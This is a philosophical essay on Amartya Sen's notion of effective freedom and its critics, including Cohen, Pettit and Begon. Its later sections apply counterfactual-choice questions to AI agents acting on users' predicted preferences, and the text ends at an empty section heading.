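# Freedom When an AI Decides as You Would Have Chosen: Sen's Effective Freedom and Freedom as Control

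## Sen's claim that a person can be free when others decide

Amartya Sen is an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1998. Much of his work on poverty, famine and collective decisions concerns what it means for a person to be free. Sen holds that a person can be free in a matter that somebody else decides, if the decision follows what the person would have chosen. This extends the usual view that people are free in a matter when they decide it themselves.

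A person has effective freedom when they get what they would choose, even if someone else decides, whereas freedom as control requires that the person's own act of choosing settle the outcome. Sen used the phrase "effective freedom" in 1992, and in earlier texts he used "indirect liberty" and "effective power" to mean much the same thing. All three phrases depend on the idea of a counterfactual choice, which is what a person would have chosen had the choice been theirs. A preference is the disposition behind such a choice. Someone who would take tea over coffee if anyone offered has that preference now, even if nobody ever offers.

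Sen is better known for the idea of capability, which at first seems to conflict with his claim that a person can be free when others decide. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1990, he describes a life as a combination of functionings, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of one's community. A person's capability is the set of alternative combinations from which that person can choose. Income is a poor guide to it, since someone with a fair income who has to spend much of it on kidney dialysis may be poor in capability. Choice is central to the definition of capability. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture he gave in Copenhagen, Sen (1987) points out that if two people go equally hungry, only the one who could have eaten is fasting, while the other is starving.

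The contrast between negative and positive freedom, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous, helps explain Sen's claim. Negative freedom, as Sen uses the term in the 1990 address, is the absence of restraints that other people or the state impose. Positive freedom is what a person can achieve, all things considered. If Sen cannot walk in the park because he is disabled, he lacks the positive freedom to walk there. If he stays away because thugs would beat him up, he lacks the negative freedom as well. Effective freedom is a form of positive freedom because it concerns what people get to do and be, regardless of who brings it about.

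### How the claim arose

Sen came to the claim through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can get from its members' preferences to a decision. In 1970 he proved a theorem known as the liberal paradox. As Pettit (2001) explains in *Capability and Freedom*, the theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a consistent and complete ranking of outcomes if it must work for any set of individual preferences, put x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and make at least two people decisive over something in their own personal sphere.

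Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, one prudish and one lewd. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to the lewd man. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads" because the prude prefers it, and "the lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads" because the lewd man prefers it. Yet both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads", so the ranking is circular, and whichever outcome the group chooses, another ranks above it.

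"Decisive" could mean that the man picks the outcome or, more weakly, that the outcome agrees with what he picks or would have picked. Several critics thought Sen was wrong to use the weaker sense. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights do not rank outcomes; they remove certain matters from the group's choice and let each person decide them. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden agrees with those who think the theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty, and argues that Sen's defence of it fails. On the critics' view, liberty depends on who chooses, which cannot be determined by comparing outcomes with preferences.

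Sen discussed liberty as control in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and again a year later in "Liberty and Social Choice". In the later essay he grants that social choice theory compares what happens with what a person would have chosen, "whether or not he actually does the choosing", and he defends the comparison. Pettit reports that Sen also points out that the theorem holds on either reading of "decisive". Sen therefore did not need the broader notion of liberty to save his result. He seems to have defended that notion because he thought the narrower one left out part of liberty, and he argued for this mostly by example.

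### The patient, the police and malaria

The first example, from the 1983 essay, is an unconscious patient with a settled preference against a certain treatment. The doctors know this and don't give the treatment, although they think it would improve the patient's chance of recovery. Sen judges that they serve the patient's liberty, and he concludes: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

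This hospital can be compared with another in which the doctors know of the same wish and override it. The patient controls nothing in either hospital. If liberty were only control, the patient would therefore have equal liberty in both, and a complaint against the overriding doctors would have to rest on some other ground. Sen thinks the patient's liberty plainly differs between the two. The doctors who follow the wish also accept a worse prospect for the patient's health, so they must be serving something other than health. Had the wish also led to the best treatment, one could say that they were serving the patient's health.

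Sen returned to the case in his Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), and gave the patient a reason for preferring one treatment. Fröhlich (2013), in *Reflexões sobre a liberdade*, retells this version. One treatment offers a faster and more probable recovery, but researchers developed it through tests on live animals, which the patient rejects on ethical grounds. The other is slower and leaves the patient worse off for a time. The person responsible for the patient chooses the slower treatment because the patient would have chosen it. Sen had just distinguished the freedom to pursue well-being from the freedom to pursue what he calls agency, the whole range of a person's aims and commitments, which may include causes that do not benefit the person. The decision reduces the patient's well-being but increases the patient's agency freedom, even though the patient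 has no part in making it.

Medical ethicists call the standard that the decider follows here substituted judgment. One can accept this standard and still hesitate to describe it, as Sen does, in terms of liberty. Perhaps the doctors show respect for the patient, or keep faith with someone who cannot hold them to account, and perhaps that is a different good from liberty. The comparison of the two hospitals shows that something of value depends on what the patient would have chosen. Calling it freedom is a further step, which Cohen (1994) resists in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* and Pettit accepts with added conditions.

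Sen's second example is about someone who is awake and competent, so it avoids the worry that indirect liberty may be only a substitute for people who, like the unconscious patient, cannot choose. A woman walks home at night and nobody attacks her, because the police keep the streets safe. She does not want to be mugged, and she gets what she wants. But the police decide where to patrol and whom to stop, and she controls none of it and may not know that it happens. Sen still says that the police serve her liberty.

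Sen's general reason for the claim, which Fröhlich reports from the Dewey Lectures, is that it is hard to imagine a complex society in which each person directly controls everything that affects them. Safety in the street, for example, depends on the actions of a great many other people. If freedom were only control, most of what makes people's lives in a modern society go as they wish would have nothing to do with freedom, and a town that got rid of its muggers would have made its residents safer but, in this respect, no freer. Sen finds that hard to believe. In the lectures he treats both "power" (whether one's choices come true) and "control" (whether one works the process oneself) as elements of freedom, and he complains that the tradition has attended mostly to control.

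The third example is malaria, which Sen takes up in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), along with hunger and other maladies, after discussing control and effective freedom in the fourth chapter. If a public campaign rids a region of malaria, officials plan it and workers carry it out. No single villager decides, or could decide, that the region will be free of the disease. For Sen, the absence of malaria still bears on the villagers' freedom, because they would choose a life without malaria if they had the choice, and the campaign lets them lead that life. "Freedom from malaria" is therefore more than a figure of speech like "free of charge", in which "free" only means that something is absent. The absence of a substance the villagers care nothing about would not bear on their freedom in this way.

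Sen (1987), in *Food and Freedom*, a lecture in Washington, treats freedom from hunger, avoidable illness and early death as positive freedoms that public action can secure. In Copenhagen the same year, he reported that Sri Lanka's death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand people in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950, a drop of almost two fifths. The government greatly expanded the medical system in that decade, "partly to tackle malaria", as Sen puts it. The number of doctors, nurses and assistant practitioners rose from 271 to 357 per million people, and from 1942 the state distributed free or subsidised food. So malaria control can explain only part of the fall. Public policy may not explain all of it either, since the death rate had already come down from 25.5 in 1930, before the food scheme began and with hardly any growth in medical staff.

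Sen's claim is about people's freedom, whereas a death rate records what happened to them. In the Copenhagen lecture he acknowledges that life expectancy measures achievement, and he connects it to freedom by remarking that nearly everyone who gets the option of living longer takes it. That seems right for malaria and early death. The officials who plan the campaign can infer what villagers would choose from what almost everybody wants, without knowing anything about any particular villager. The patient's companion has to know one person's convictions about animal experiments, which many other patients would not share. The less widely a want is shared, the more Sen's claim depends on somebody knowing the individual well.

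Sen does not dwell on another difference between these cases. The police and the campaign leave people with more choices afterwards. The woman still decides where to walk, and a villager without fever can work, travel or do neither. The companion's decision selects an outcome for the patient without giving the patient more choices at the time. Some public action goes further than the campaign and gives people back direct control. When crops failed in India after independence, governments prevented famine largely by offering work for wages, often in cash, and people then bought their own food. This increased both their effective freedom, in Sen's sense, and their freedom as control.

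### Kim's Sunday: opportunity and process

Sen put a limit on his own claim, and early signs of it appear in the Copenhagen lecture. Standard economics values a set of options by its best member. If a consumer loses every option except the one they would have picked anyway, the standard account treats them as no worse off. Sen disagrees, because choosing may itself be one of the valuable things that people do. He writes x/S for choosing x from the set of options S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, the person may still end up with x, but x/T is different from x/S. For example, fasting means going without food when one could have eaten. A person who has no food available eats just as little but is not fasting.

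The change can also alter what the person wants. Sen says that he might choose *The Times* over every other newspaper, but turn to another paper if the government insisted that people read nothing but *The Times*. A man who would choose *The Times* at an ordinary news stand may not choose it once somebody has made it compulsory, so anyone using the test of counterfactual choice should apply it carefully.

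In later work Sen sorted these points into two aspects of freedom, opportunity and process. The opportunity aspect concerns a person's ability to achieve what he or she has reason to value. The process aspect concerns how things come about, and in particular whether other people force them on the person. *The Idea of Justice* (2009) contains an example that shows the difference. Kim decides one Sunday to stay at home rather than go out and do something active. In the first version, he does so. In the second, thugs drag him out and throw him into a gutter, so he does not get what he wanted and others have forced him. In the third, the thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten severe punishment if he leaves. Kim stays at home, as he would have done without the threat.

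The thugs have clearly damaged the process aspect of Kim's freedom. Whether they have also damaged the opportunity aspect depends on how one describes an outcome. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is where a person ends up, from the comprehensive outcome, which includes how the person got there and what the alternatives were. Judged by the culmination outcome, Kim has lost no opportunity, since he wanted to be at home and is at home. He has lost something if the comprehensive outcome is what counts, because he wanted to stay at home by his own choice (x/S in the 1987 notation) and is instead staying there under orders (x/T). Sen prefers the comprehensive description.

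So on Sen's own account, getting what one would have chosen is not enough for freedom, since Kim gets that on his third Sunday and is still unfree. It is less clear what he lacks that the unconscious patient has. The thugs threaten Kim, whereas the doctors don't threaten the patient. But the thugs also take no interest in what Kim wants. They would have kept him in even if he had longed to go out, whereas the doctors act as they do because of the patient's wish. Because Sen's example combines threats with indifference, it doesn't show how each affects Kim's freedom. If the thugs instead found out each Sunday what Kim would like to do and commanded him, under threat, to do exactly that, most people would probably still call him unfree, even though his wishes would govern everything that happened to him. If the threats were also removed and someone quietly arranged Kim's Sundays according to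 his wishes, people would probably disagree about whether he was free.

Software can now fill roughly that last role. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying things or writing to people, on a user's behalf. Suppose that an agent uses years of a woman's messages and purchases to predict correctly which holiday she would book, and books it before she has thought about it. She resembles Sen's patient in that the decision follows what she would have chosen, and she differs from Kim in that nobody threatens her. But Sen looked beyond control because nobody can control everything. His patient could not choose, and no villager could have rid the region of malaria alone, whereas this woman could easily have picked her own holiday in an evening. The question is whether she was still free in this matter and, if not, what the agent would have had to do differently.

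## Arguments over whether a matched preference amounts to freedom

When a noisy neighbour moves away for his own reasons, the man next door gets the quiet evenings he would have chosen. His preference is met as fully as that of the woman whose agent booked the right holiday. Yet few people would say that the neighbour's move made the man freer. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that much of what Sen calls freedom is good fortune of this kind, and the later argument about effective freedom is largely an attempt to distinguish freedom from good fortune.

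### Cohen's dilemma

Cohen published the objection in his 1993 essay "Equality of What?" and repeated it the next year in a review of Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. As Begon (2015) explains in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Cohen and Sen agreed that counting people's goods is a poor way to measure how they are doing, and that measuring their happiness is too narrow. Both looked instead at what goods do for people, which Cohen called "midfare" and Sen called "capability". Cohen objected that Sen's term describes only part of what goods do for people. A baby gets nourishment from milk without exercising any capability. Adults can also benefit without doing anything, as when they get nourishment from a drip, or health from sunshine or from living in a place without malaria.

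Cohen argued that this leaves Sen with a dilemma. If "freedom" means only that things turn out as a person would like, the villagers have freedom from malaria, but the man with the quiet evenings has become freer too, and the word no longer implies control. If Sen keeps to the strict meaning, on which freedom is control, then an approach that measures people's advantage by their freedom must leave out whatever they receive passively. Cohen called this picture of well-being "athletic", since it treats a life as going well only where the person has worked for it.

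Cohen did not dismiss benefits that people receive passively. In the 1994 review he separated two things that people value when they use their freedom successfully: that the world conforms to their will, and that they are the ones who make it conform. He added that the second sometimes matters little. He could therefore welcome a malaria campaign as warmly as Sen did, while still denying that a person who gets the first without the second has thereby gained freedom.

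Sen replied in the same volume as the 1993 essay. He wrote that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He held that active choice is an important part of living freely, but that other people's choices can also do a great deal to help a person live as he or she would like, and that what public action achieves in this way still counts towards freedom. This answers the charge of athleticism, since people don't have to earn their health for it to count. It does much less to resolve the other half of the dilemma. Cohen had asked why such help should count as freedom and not simply as a good thing, and Sen mostly restates that it does.

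Olsaretti (2005) gave the reply more support. On her account, being healthy or well fed adds to a person's well-being only if the person endorses it. People are most likely to endorse a way of living if they choose it freely, and they are better placed to choose freely if they could also have gone without it. So freedom matters to well-being because it helps people endorse their lives. Endorsement takes no strenuous activity, since it is enough that nobody forces the thing on the person. Villagers who are glad to be rid of malaria can meet that standard without doing anything themselves.

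Begon thinks the standard is too easy to meet, because hypnosis or brainwashing could leave people content with lives that someone else had picked for them. Olsaretti had considered the related worry that force might sometimes produce endorsement, and answered that nobody knows enough to say when it would do so in the long run. Begon finds this answer unsatisfactory because it protects people only until somebody learns how to meddle effectively. Olsaretti's argument also explains why freedom is good for people, but it doesn't explain why living without malaria is a case of freedom, as Sen claims it is.

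Begon accepts Cohen's strict meaning of the word but rejects the other half of his dilemma. For her, capability is a goal for governments, not a full account of what makes a life go well. A government can aim to give people control over the central parts of their lives, because it respects them as agents, and still grant that sunshine does them good. It can also value the removal of hunger or disease as a means to that control, since people who no longer fear starvation can afford to leave a job they hate, and well-fed people think more clearly. This position is consistent, but it gives up Sen's claim. Unless the villagers had some control over the campaign, the absence of malaria makes them healthier and gives them more opportunities but is not itself one of their freedoms.

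Cohen objected to matches that come about by luck, so one can answer Cohen by showing that a match is no accident. That reply doesn't answer Sugden's more basic objection from 1985. Sugden thinks that liberty concerns choice, so a preference that the person never gets to act on is irrelevant to it, however reliably other people satisfy that preference.

### Pettit's conditions

Pettit set out to defend Sen in 2001. He agrees with Cohen that getting what one prefers by luck is not freedom, and with Sen that a person can be free without doing the choosing. He says a person is free in a matter only if their preference is decisive in it, and he explains in stages what "decisive" has to mean.

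He first argues that the preference must be one the person has now, because otherwise following it gives that person no power. Doctors who acted on what a patient would have wanted after a different upbringing would be obeying someone who does not exist. What the person prefers may still depend on circumstances. If a woman prefers the window open when she is alone and shut when a guest is cold, her household follows her preference by doing what she would want that evening.

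The preference must also bring about the outcome. Suppose a man eats whatever his sister cooks, and the two happen to share the same tastes. He gets the dinner he would have chosen almost every night, but if his tastes alone changed, she would still cook the same food. Pettit requires that he get it "because it is my preference, and not for any other reason". The sister could meet this requirement by asking him what he wants or by relying on what he told her last year. Pettit also allows deciders to guess, under threat of dismissal if they guess wrong. They may even aim to please somebody else with similar wishes, as long as the person they decide for accepts this only because it delivers what he or she wants.

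An arrangement of that last kind gives the person what Pettit calls virtual control. A householder has virtual control of her garden if she leaves it to a gardener but would change the instructions as soon as she disliked the result. She may never intervene, and the gardener need not know she is watching, but she must be able to notice when the garden stops suiting her, and her intervention must work. Pettit (2009), in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, presents the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of Sen's distinction between direct and indirect control, and as one that should appeal to Sen. An unconscious patient lacks virtual control because he can neither notice nor intervene, so either the doctors must follow what they know of his wishes or someone else must watch on his behalf.

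Pettit's next condition is content-independence: the person gets whichever option he or she prefers. The argument for it comes from Isaiah Berlin, and Sen had used it too. If getting what one prefers were enough for freedom, a prisoner who wants to get out could become free by learning to prefer his locked cell. To be free in this choice, he must be able to stay or leave, whichever he prefers. Pettit grants that people may ordinarily say a contented prisoner stays inside freely, but he denies that this amounts to freedom. Sen accepts the condition, and his objection to valuing a set of options by its best member alone depends on it.

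Pettit's last condition, favour-independence, is his own addition. A person's preference must still settle the outcome if those with power over the matter stop being well disposed towards that person. The condition comes from the republican tradition, in which a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Pettit supports it with a second argument about adapting one's preferences. Someone who is always out of favour with a powerful master does not get what they want. If freedom did not require favour-independence, this person could become free by learning to like the master, or by no longer minding having to flatter him. Pettit thinks nobody would call the result freedom.

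Unlike the prisoner who learns to love his cell, the flatterer gains options, because the master now lets him have whichever one he likes. One could say that he has won a little freedom by humiliating himself. The argument from adaptation is therefore weaker for favour than for content, and the case for the favour condition depends more on another of Pettit's examples.

Pettit argues that people can get what they prefer, whatever that is, and still lack the freedom that capability requires. He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. The potentate pays for food centres, foreign teachers and cheap public helicopters, and he flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. The subjects flourish, and he does not mind if some of them ignore what he provides. Pettit also supposes that the generosity will probably last. He still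 thinks the subjects lack this freedom, because they have these things only as long as one man chooses to provide them, and nothing obliges him to continue.

Cohen thought access was what mattered, and he had written that people have access to anything they actually have, however they came to have it. Pettit suspects that Cohen had overlooked cases like the potentate. He then varies the story so that the subjects can do even better by fawning on the ruler and his favourites. Most readers will find this repellent, but fawning is degrading whatever one thinks about freedom, so the first version is the cleaner test, though it is harder to say what is wrong in it. Pettit mentions how fragile the subjects' position is, but he has also stipulated that the money will probably keep coming. The remaining objection is that the subjects could do nothing about it if the potentate changed his mind.

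In the 2009 chapter, Pettit describes freedom as a status that people have when institutions protect them equally against one another and against the state. Andrew I. Cohen (not the Cohen of the dilemma) raises a difficulty in his 2010 review of *Amartya Sen*, the volume that contains the chapter. Suppose that people without political rights gain some voting rights, but still cannot run businesses, divorce or travel as other citizens can. They seem freer than before, but they still lack equal status, so on this account they remain simply unfree. Pettit's 2001 version handles such cases better, because there he says that favour-independence may come in degrees.

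### The conditions written as a function

The conditions are easier to compare if we write the outcome as a function, f(p, d). Here p is the person's preference between two options, A and B, and d is the decider's attitude to the person, which may be friendly, indifferent or hostile. The actual preference and attitude are p₀ and d₀.

- The person gets what he or she prefers if f(p₀, d₀) = p₀.
- Content-independence holds if f(p, d₀) = p for both values of p.
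- Favour-independence, added to content-independence, gives f(p, d) = p for both values of p and every value of d.

The first formula concerns only the actual case, so a coincidence can satisfy it. Content-independence varies the preference while holding the decider's attitude fixed, and Pettit's full test varies both. When the preference is varied in these formulas, nothing else should change with it. If the sister's tastes changed along with the man's, dinner would seem to follow his preference, but if only his tastes change, f gives fish for every value of p.

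When there are just two options, an outcome that tracks a person's preference is automatically content-independent. If she gets A because she prefers it, and would have got something else had she preferred otherwise, she could only have got B. With more options, an outcome can track a preference without being content-independent. For example, a clinic may give each patient whichever of two drugs she prefers, but never let anyone refuse both. A patient there gets the drug she prefers because she prefers it, but a preference for no drug would have had no effect.

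The outcome can also be independent of the ruler's favour without following anyone's preference. If f(p, d) = A for every p and d, then everyone gets A however the ruler feels. Pettit asks whether such an assurance might be all that people need, but thinks it could hardly exist by itself. A ruler who can stop people from opting out of a benefit can presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would have to stay in his favour. This argument is less convincing when a rule provides the benefit, because a constitution might compel every child to attend school and give no official the power to turn a child away.

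List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, formalized Pettit's conception of freedom and argued that it closely resembles the freedom in Sen's 1970 theorem. If it does, Pettit may have taken on the liberal paradox along with Sen's idea, as List's title suggests.

The table applies the conditions to the neighbour who moves away, to the potentate and to Sen's own examples.

| Case | Does the outcome depend on the person's preference? | Would the opposite preference have prevailed? | Would the preference still prevail without goodwill? |
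|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy neighbour moves away | No | No | No, since it settles nothing even now |
| Doctors follow the unconscious patient's wish | Yes | Yes | Only if something besides goodwill binds the doctors |
| The potentate provides services | Yes, since each subject may use them or not | Yes | No |
| The police keep the streets safe | Not on one resident's alone | In part: she cannot call off the patrols, but she can still take risks | Only if residents can make the police answer to them |
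| Officials eradicate malaria | Not on one villager's alone | No | Only if villagers can make the officials answer to them |

The patient's case is the strongest of Sen's examples. The doctors withhold treatment against their own medical judgement, which is good evidence that the patient's wish decides the outcome. They would surely have treated a patient who wanted treatment, since they already favoured it. Sen does not say what they would do if they cared less about the patient. If hospital rules obliged the staff to follow a known refusal, the patient's preference would pass every test. If the patient could rely only on the doctors' kindness, they would be in the same position as the potentate's subjects, and worse off in one respect, because an unconscious person cannot complain.

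### One villager against the malaria campaign

The malaria campaign leaves the individual the least room to choose otherwise, since a villager's wish for the disease to remain would not stop it. The police leave more room, because people who live in safety can still put themselves at risk. Begon notes that a villager could in principle do something similar by travelling to a place that still has malaria, but she sets this aside because people in conditions of scarcity lack the resources.

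Pettit gives his answer for the police, but one can extend it to malaria. He assumes that citizens share the woman's wish not to be mugged and would openly avow it, and that the police patrol the streets for that reason. If the police stopped serving her wish, they would also stop serving everyone else's, and the citizens would force them to change. Her preference is therefore in control as one of many like it. According to Pettit, a democratic government may be under such pressure because it fears the voters' reaction or has to respond to activists who speak for people like them. Its members may also have to live under their own laws, and so suffer from their own bad decisions.

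With many people, the outcome is a function of many preferences, f(p₁, ..., pₙ, d). A campaign that answered to the villagers' preferences would stop if those preferences all changed together, but would go on if only one villager's changed. So the villagers have control as a body, while any one of them gets what she wants only as long as she wants what the others want. Berlin's example of the prisoner was supposed to rule out making freedom depend in this way on what a person wants. A villager at odds with the majority could make herself free by adopting its wishes, just as the prisoner could by learning to love his cell. Pettit may see the difficulty, since he claims only that such cases approximate indirect freedom, at a very modest level and in a collective form.

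Although nobody wants malaria, Begon takes the loss of that option seriously, partly because the same reasoning covers losses that people do mind. A new industry, for example, may bring jobs that a region needs but destroy a landscape that some of its people want to live with. Begon argues that the group must decide in all such cases. Just as a woman may choose sterilisation but a government may not impose it on her, a group may choose to rid its region of malaria, but a government should not do so without consulting the people who live there.

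Begon requires more for freedom than Pettit does. Begon imagines a potentate who sets up schools and hospitals and then hands them to an independent body over which he has no influence. Nobody's access depends on his favour, so Pettit's conditions are met. But the population had no say in whether the services should exist or what form they should take, and Begon thinks it still lacks an important kind of freedom.

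She also limits what a group may decide. The people affected by a decision should make it, they should make it together only where it necessarily affects them all, and it should leave individuals in control of the central parts of their own lives. She compares two vaccines, each of which protects against a serious but rarely fatal disease and works only if most people take it. A group may make a vaccine compulsory if it has no side effects, but probably not if it makes about half the people who take it infertile, because that would deprive many of them of control over whether they have children.

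One vote in a large group controls very little. In a village of 101 voters, a single vote settles a majority decision only when the other hundred split evenly. Begon responds that the purpose of the vote is to show respect. A government that acts without asking anyone insults everyone, including those who would have agreed, whereas a voter who is outvoted has not been insulted in this way. Respect is a good reason to hold a vote, but Begon began by agreeing with Cohen that real freedom is genuine control over one's life. The vote gives an outvoted villager equal standing with the others, but no such control over whether malaria stays.

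Suppose an unelected but competent government ends malaria in some villages without asking anybody. Sen would say the villagers have gained freedom. Pettit would agree only if they could make the government answer to them. Begon would say they have gained health and the opportunities that come with it, but that someone else has settled a matter that was theirs to decide.

### Volunteers and servants

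Pettit thought Sen's own argument supported favour-independence, but Sen declined to adopt it. In his reply, published in the *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001), Sen compares three situations a disabled woman might be in. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In the second, volunteers with goodwill always help her, and she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she can also go out whenever she wants, because she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Qizilbash quotes all three in full in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*.

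On Pettit's conditions, the woman is free to move around only if she has the servants. With the volunteers she is unfree, just as she is with no help. Sen finds this unacceptable because she can go out with the volunteers' help but is stuck indoors without any, and he thinks that is a difference in freedom. Her capability is the same with volunteers or servants, since both give her the same opportunity. Sen did not deny that Pettit had identified a real aspect of freedom, but he objected to treating it as the only one, and in 2009 he criticised the republican view for its "single focus". Qizilbash doubts that Pettit would mind this criticism, since Pettit admits that he deliberately narrowed the meaning of a word that can be used in many ways.

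Pettit can reply that volunteers are better than nothing without calling the difference freedom, since he grants that the potentate's subjects are much better off than they were. He could also use his remark about degrees. A woman who relies on one volunteer depends on that person's mood, but if twenty people are willing to help, no single one of them can keep her at home. She would have a good deal of favour-independence even though all of them act from goodwill. Sen writes "volunteers", in the plural, which may partly explain why her position seems so secure.

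Begon sides with Pettit about what governments should provide. She concedes that the volunteers may increase the woman's freedom. But their goodwill may end, and a person who has to win it to leave the house can neither plan her life with confidence nor expect others to respect her as an agent. Begon would therefore have governments secure help that does not depend on goodwill. (In a footnote she suggests replacing the servants with machines, for readers with ethical concerns about employing them.) This is compatible with most of what Sen says. He could accept that a state should guarantee the woman a paid helper and still insist that the volunteers who come today make her freer.

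Qizilbash tries to distinguish volunteers from servants without using Pettit's conditions. Sen often mentions self-respect among the things that people have reason to value. If the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers, then she can achieve it with the servants but not with the volunteers, so her capability differs between the two situations. This argument works only for a woman who minds being dependent. A woman who is at ease with her volunteers is equally insecure by Pettit's test, because he holds that her freedom depends on what other people have the power to do, whether or not she minds.

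Qizilbash also discusses Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whom Pettit uses as an example in later work. Her husband Torvald lets her do nearly anything she likes within the customs of the time, except eat macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts. Pettit considers her unfree because Torvald could stop her whenever he pleased. Qizilbash argues that capability theorists should worry about her too, because she tells Torvald at the end of the play that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to. This complaint is about where her preferences came from, and it is separate from Pettit's because she would still need Torvald's permission even if her tastes were entirely her own.

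Sen's view of goodwill is thus fairly clear, but it is less clear whether he thought the preference must bring about the outcome. Pettit builds that requirement into his account of Sen's freedom, though he says he will not try to defend Sen against Cohen's accusation that he often counts accidental satisfaction as freedom. Begon, by contrast, takes "effective freedom" in *Inequality Reexamined* to cover cases in which the world merely happens to conform to a person's will. She quotes Sen's later remark that a person's freedom increases when something he or she values occurs, even if the person "had nothing to do with the occurrence". That remark fits either reading. It could describe the unconscious patient, who took no part in the doctors' decision although his wish was the reason for it, or the man whose neighbour moved away for reasons unrelated to his wish.

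## Where "what the person would have chosen" gives no answer or the wrong one

All of Pettit's conditions assume that the person has a preference that the outcome can follow. The formula f(p, d) = p requires that the person get p, but it gives no way to find out what p is. This causes little trouble in Sen's examples, since nobody would choose malaria and the unconscious patient had made his views on animal experiments plain. In other cases, "what the person would have chosen" fits several choices or none, and sometimes it fits a choice that the decider has brought about.

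### The person as they are, better informed, or after reflection

"What the person would have chosen" can have two answers when the person has his facts wrong. Suppose Sen's patient refuses the faster treatment because researchers tested it on live animals, and he believes they didn't test the slower one that way. In fact they tested both on animals. He would have chosen the slower treatment if the doctors had simply asked him, but the faster one if they had first told him the truth, since the slower one would then have no advantage for him.

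Pettit's demand that the preference be one the person has now doesn't necessarily favour the uninformed answer. Pettit explains in a note that a preference on an issue covers every case in which the issue could arise. The patient already prefers the faster treatment if animals suffered for both treatments, and they did. Doctors who give him the faster treatment therefore act on a preference he already has, and correct only his belief about which case he is in.

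Suppose instead that his facts are right, but a month of reading moral philosophy would have persuaded him to accept animal experiments and choose the faster treatment. Nothing in his present outlook favours that choice. Even if he is already disposed to accept good arguments, he does not yet have the preference they would give him, just as a man who would learn Greek if he took lessons cannot yet read it. Doctors who act on a conclusion he never reached let preferences he might have had, rather than his own, determine his treatment.

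Idealisation can go much further. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes a 1986 proposal by Peter Railton based on what a man would want himself to pursue if he knew everything about himself and his circumstances and never reasoned badly. This may be a sensible way to define what is good for him, but it is a risky guide to his freedom because the decider has to imagine this perfect reasoner. A doctor who cares most about fast recovery will easily conclude that a fully informed patient would too. Berlin warned that rulers could bully people in the name of their "real" selves, and a decider who idealises enough can treat any refusal as a mistake. The perfect reasoner may also lack reasons that the actual person has. A tourist in a strange city has good reason to buy a map, but she would have none if she already knew every street.

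A person's preferences can also change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Pettit's demand for a present preference favours ordering the food, unless Alice, even while she craves a burger, also still wants the assistant to hold her to the plan. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life if he took it up. Whether someone should push him into it depends on whether they go by his preferences before or after he becomes a poet. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every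 set of preferences the person might come to have.

Sen's claim holds up well when the decider corrects the patient's factual mistakes without changing his aims. In the cases of Alice and the would-be poet, the decider can follow one wish only by overruling another, and so has to choose between them, which the counterfactual choice was supposed to do. Someone who acts on the conclusions they imagine the patient would reach in moral philosophy may be doing him good, but is no longer serving his freedom.

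### Preferences that form only in choosing

A young doctor has two job offers, one from the hospital in her home town and one from a research ship. She has thought hard about both and cannot say that she prefers either. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary on the ship would settle the matter, but it doesn't. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. The doctor still has to pick, and she may come to love life at sea only after choosing it. Someone who accepts the ship's offer on her behalf cannot appeal to what she would have chosen, because although she would certainly have chosen one of the jobs, there may be no fact about which one.

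Psychologists have found something similar in much less weighty decisions. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that how someone asks the question affects the preference they construct. This may also be why some people give researchers different answers to the same question a few weeks apart. A decider who asks such a person which bet they prefer will get an answer that depends on how he asks.

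*Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on welfare economics, uses "superposition" for preferences that vary with context in a way that no single stable ranking can capture. The woman who wants the window open when she is alone and shut when a guest is cold is not an example, since one rule covers everything she wants. Where there is no such rule, the paper introduces a "selector", which fixes the ranking that counts. These definitions don't show how common such preferences are, but they do show that the difficulty moves to the selector, because whoever controls it decides for the person.

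A defender of Sen can answer that the doctor's preferences leave only these two posts unranked. She would turn down a job in insurance, so someone who accepts either medical post for her respects that preference and goes against no wish of hers. This is enough when little is at stake, as when a friend picks between two brands of rice. With a career, the doctor might complain that she was about to make up her mind, and that he has given her a job without the commitment that would have come from choosing it. Her effective freedom extends to the jobs she would refuse, but not to the choice between the hospital and the ship, because there is no choice of hers for anyone else to follow.

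### When imagining a choice changes the facts

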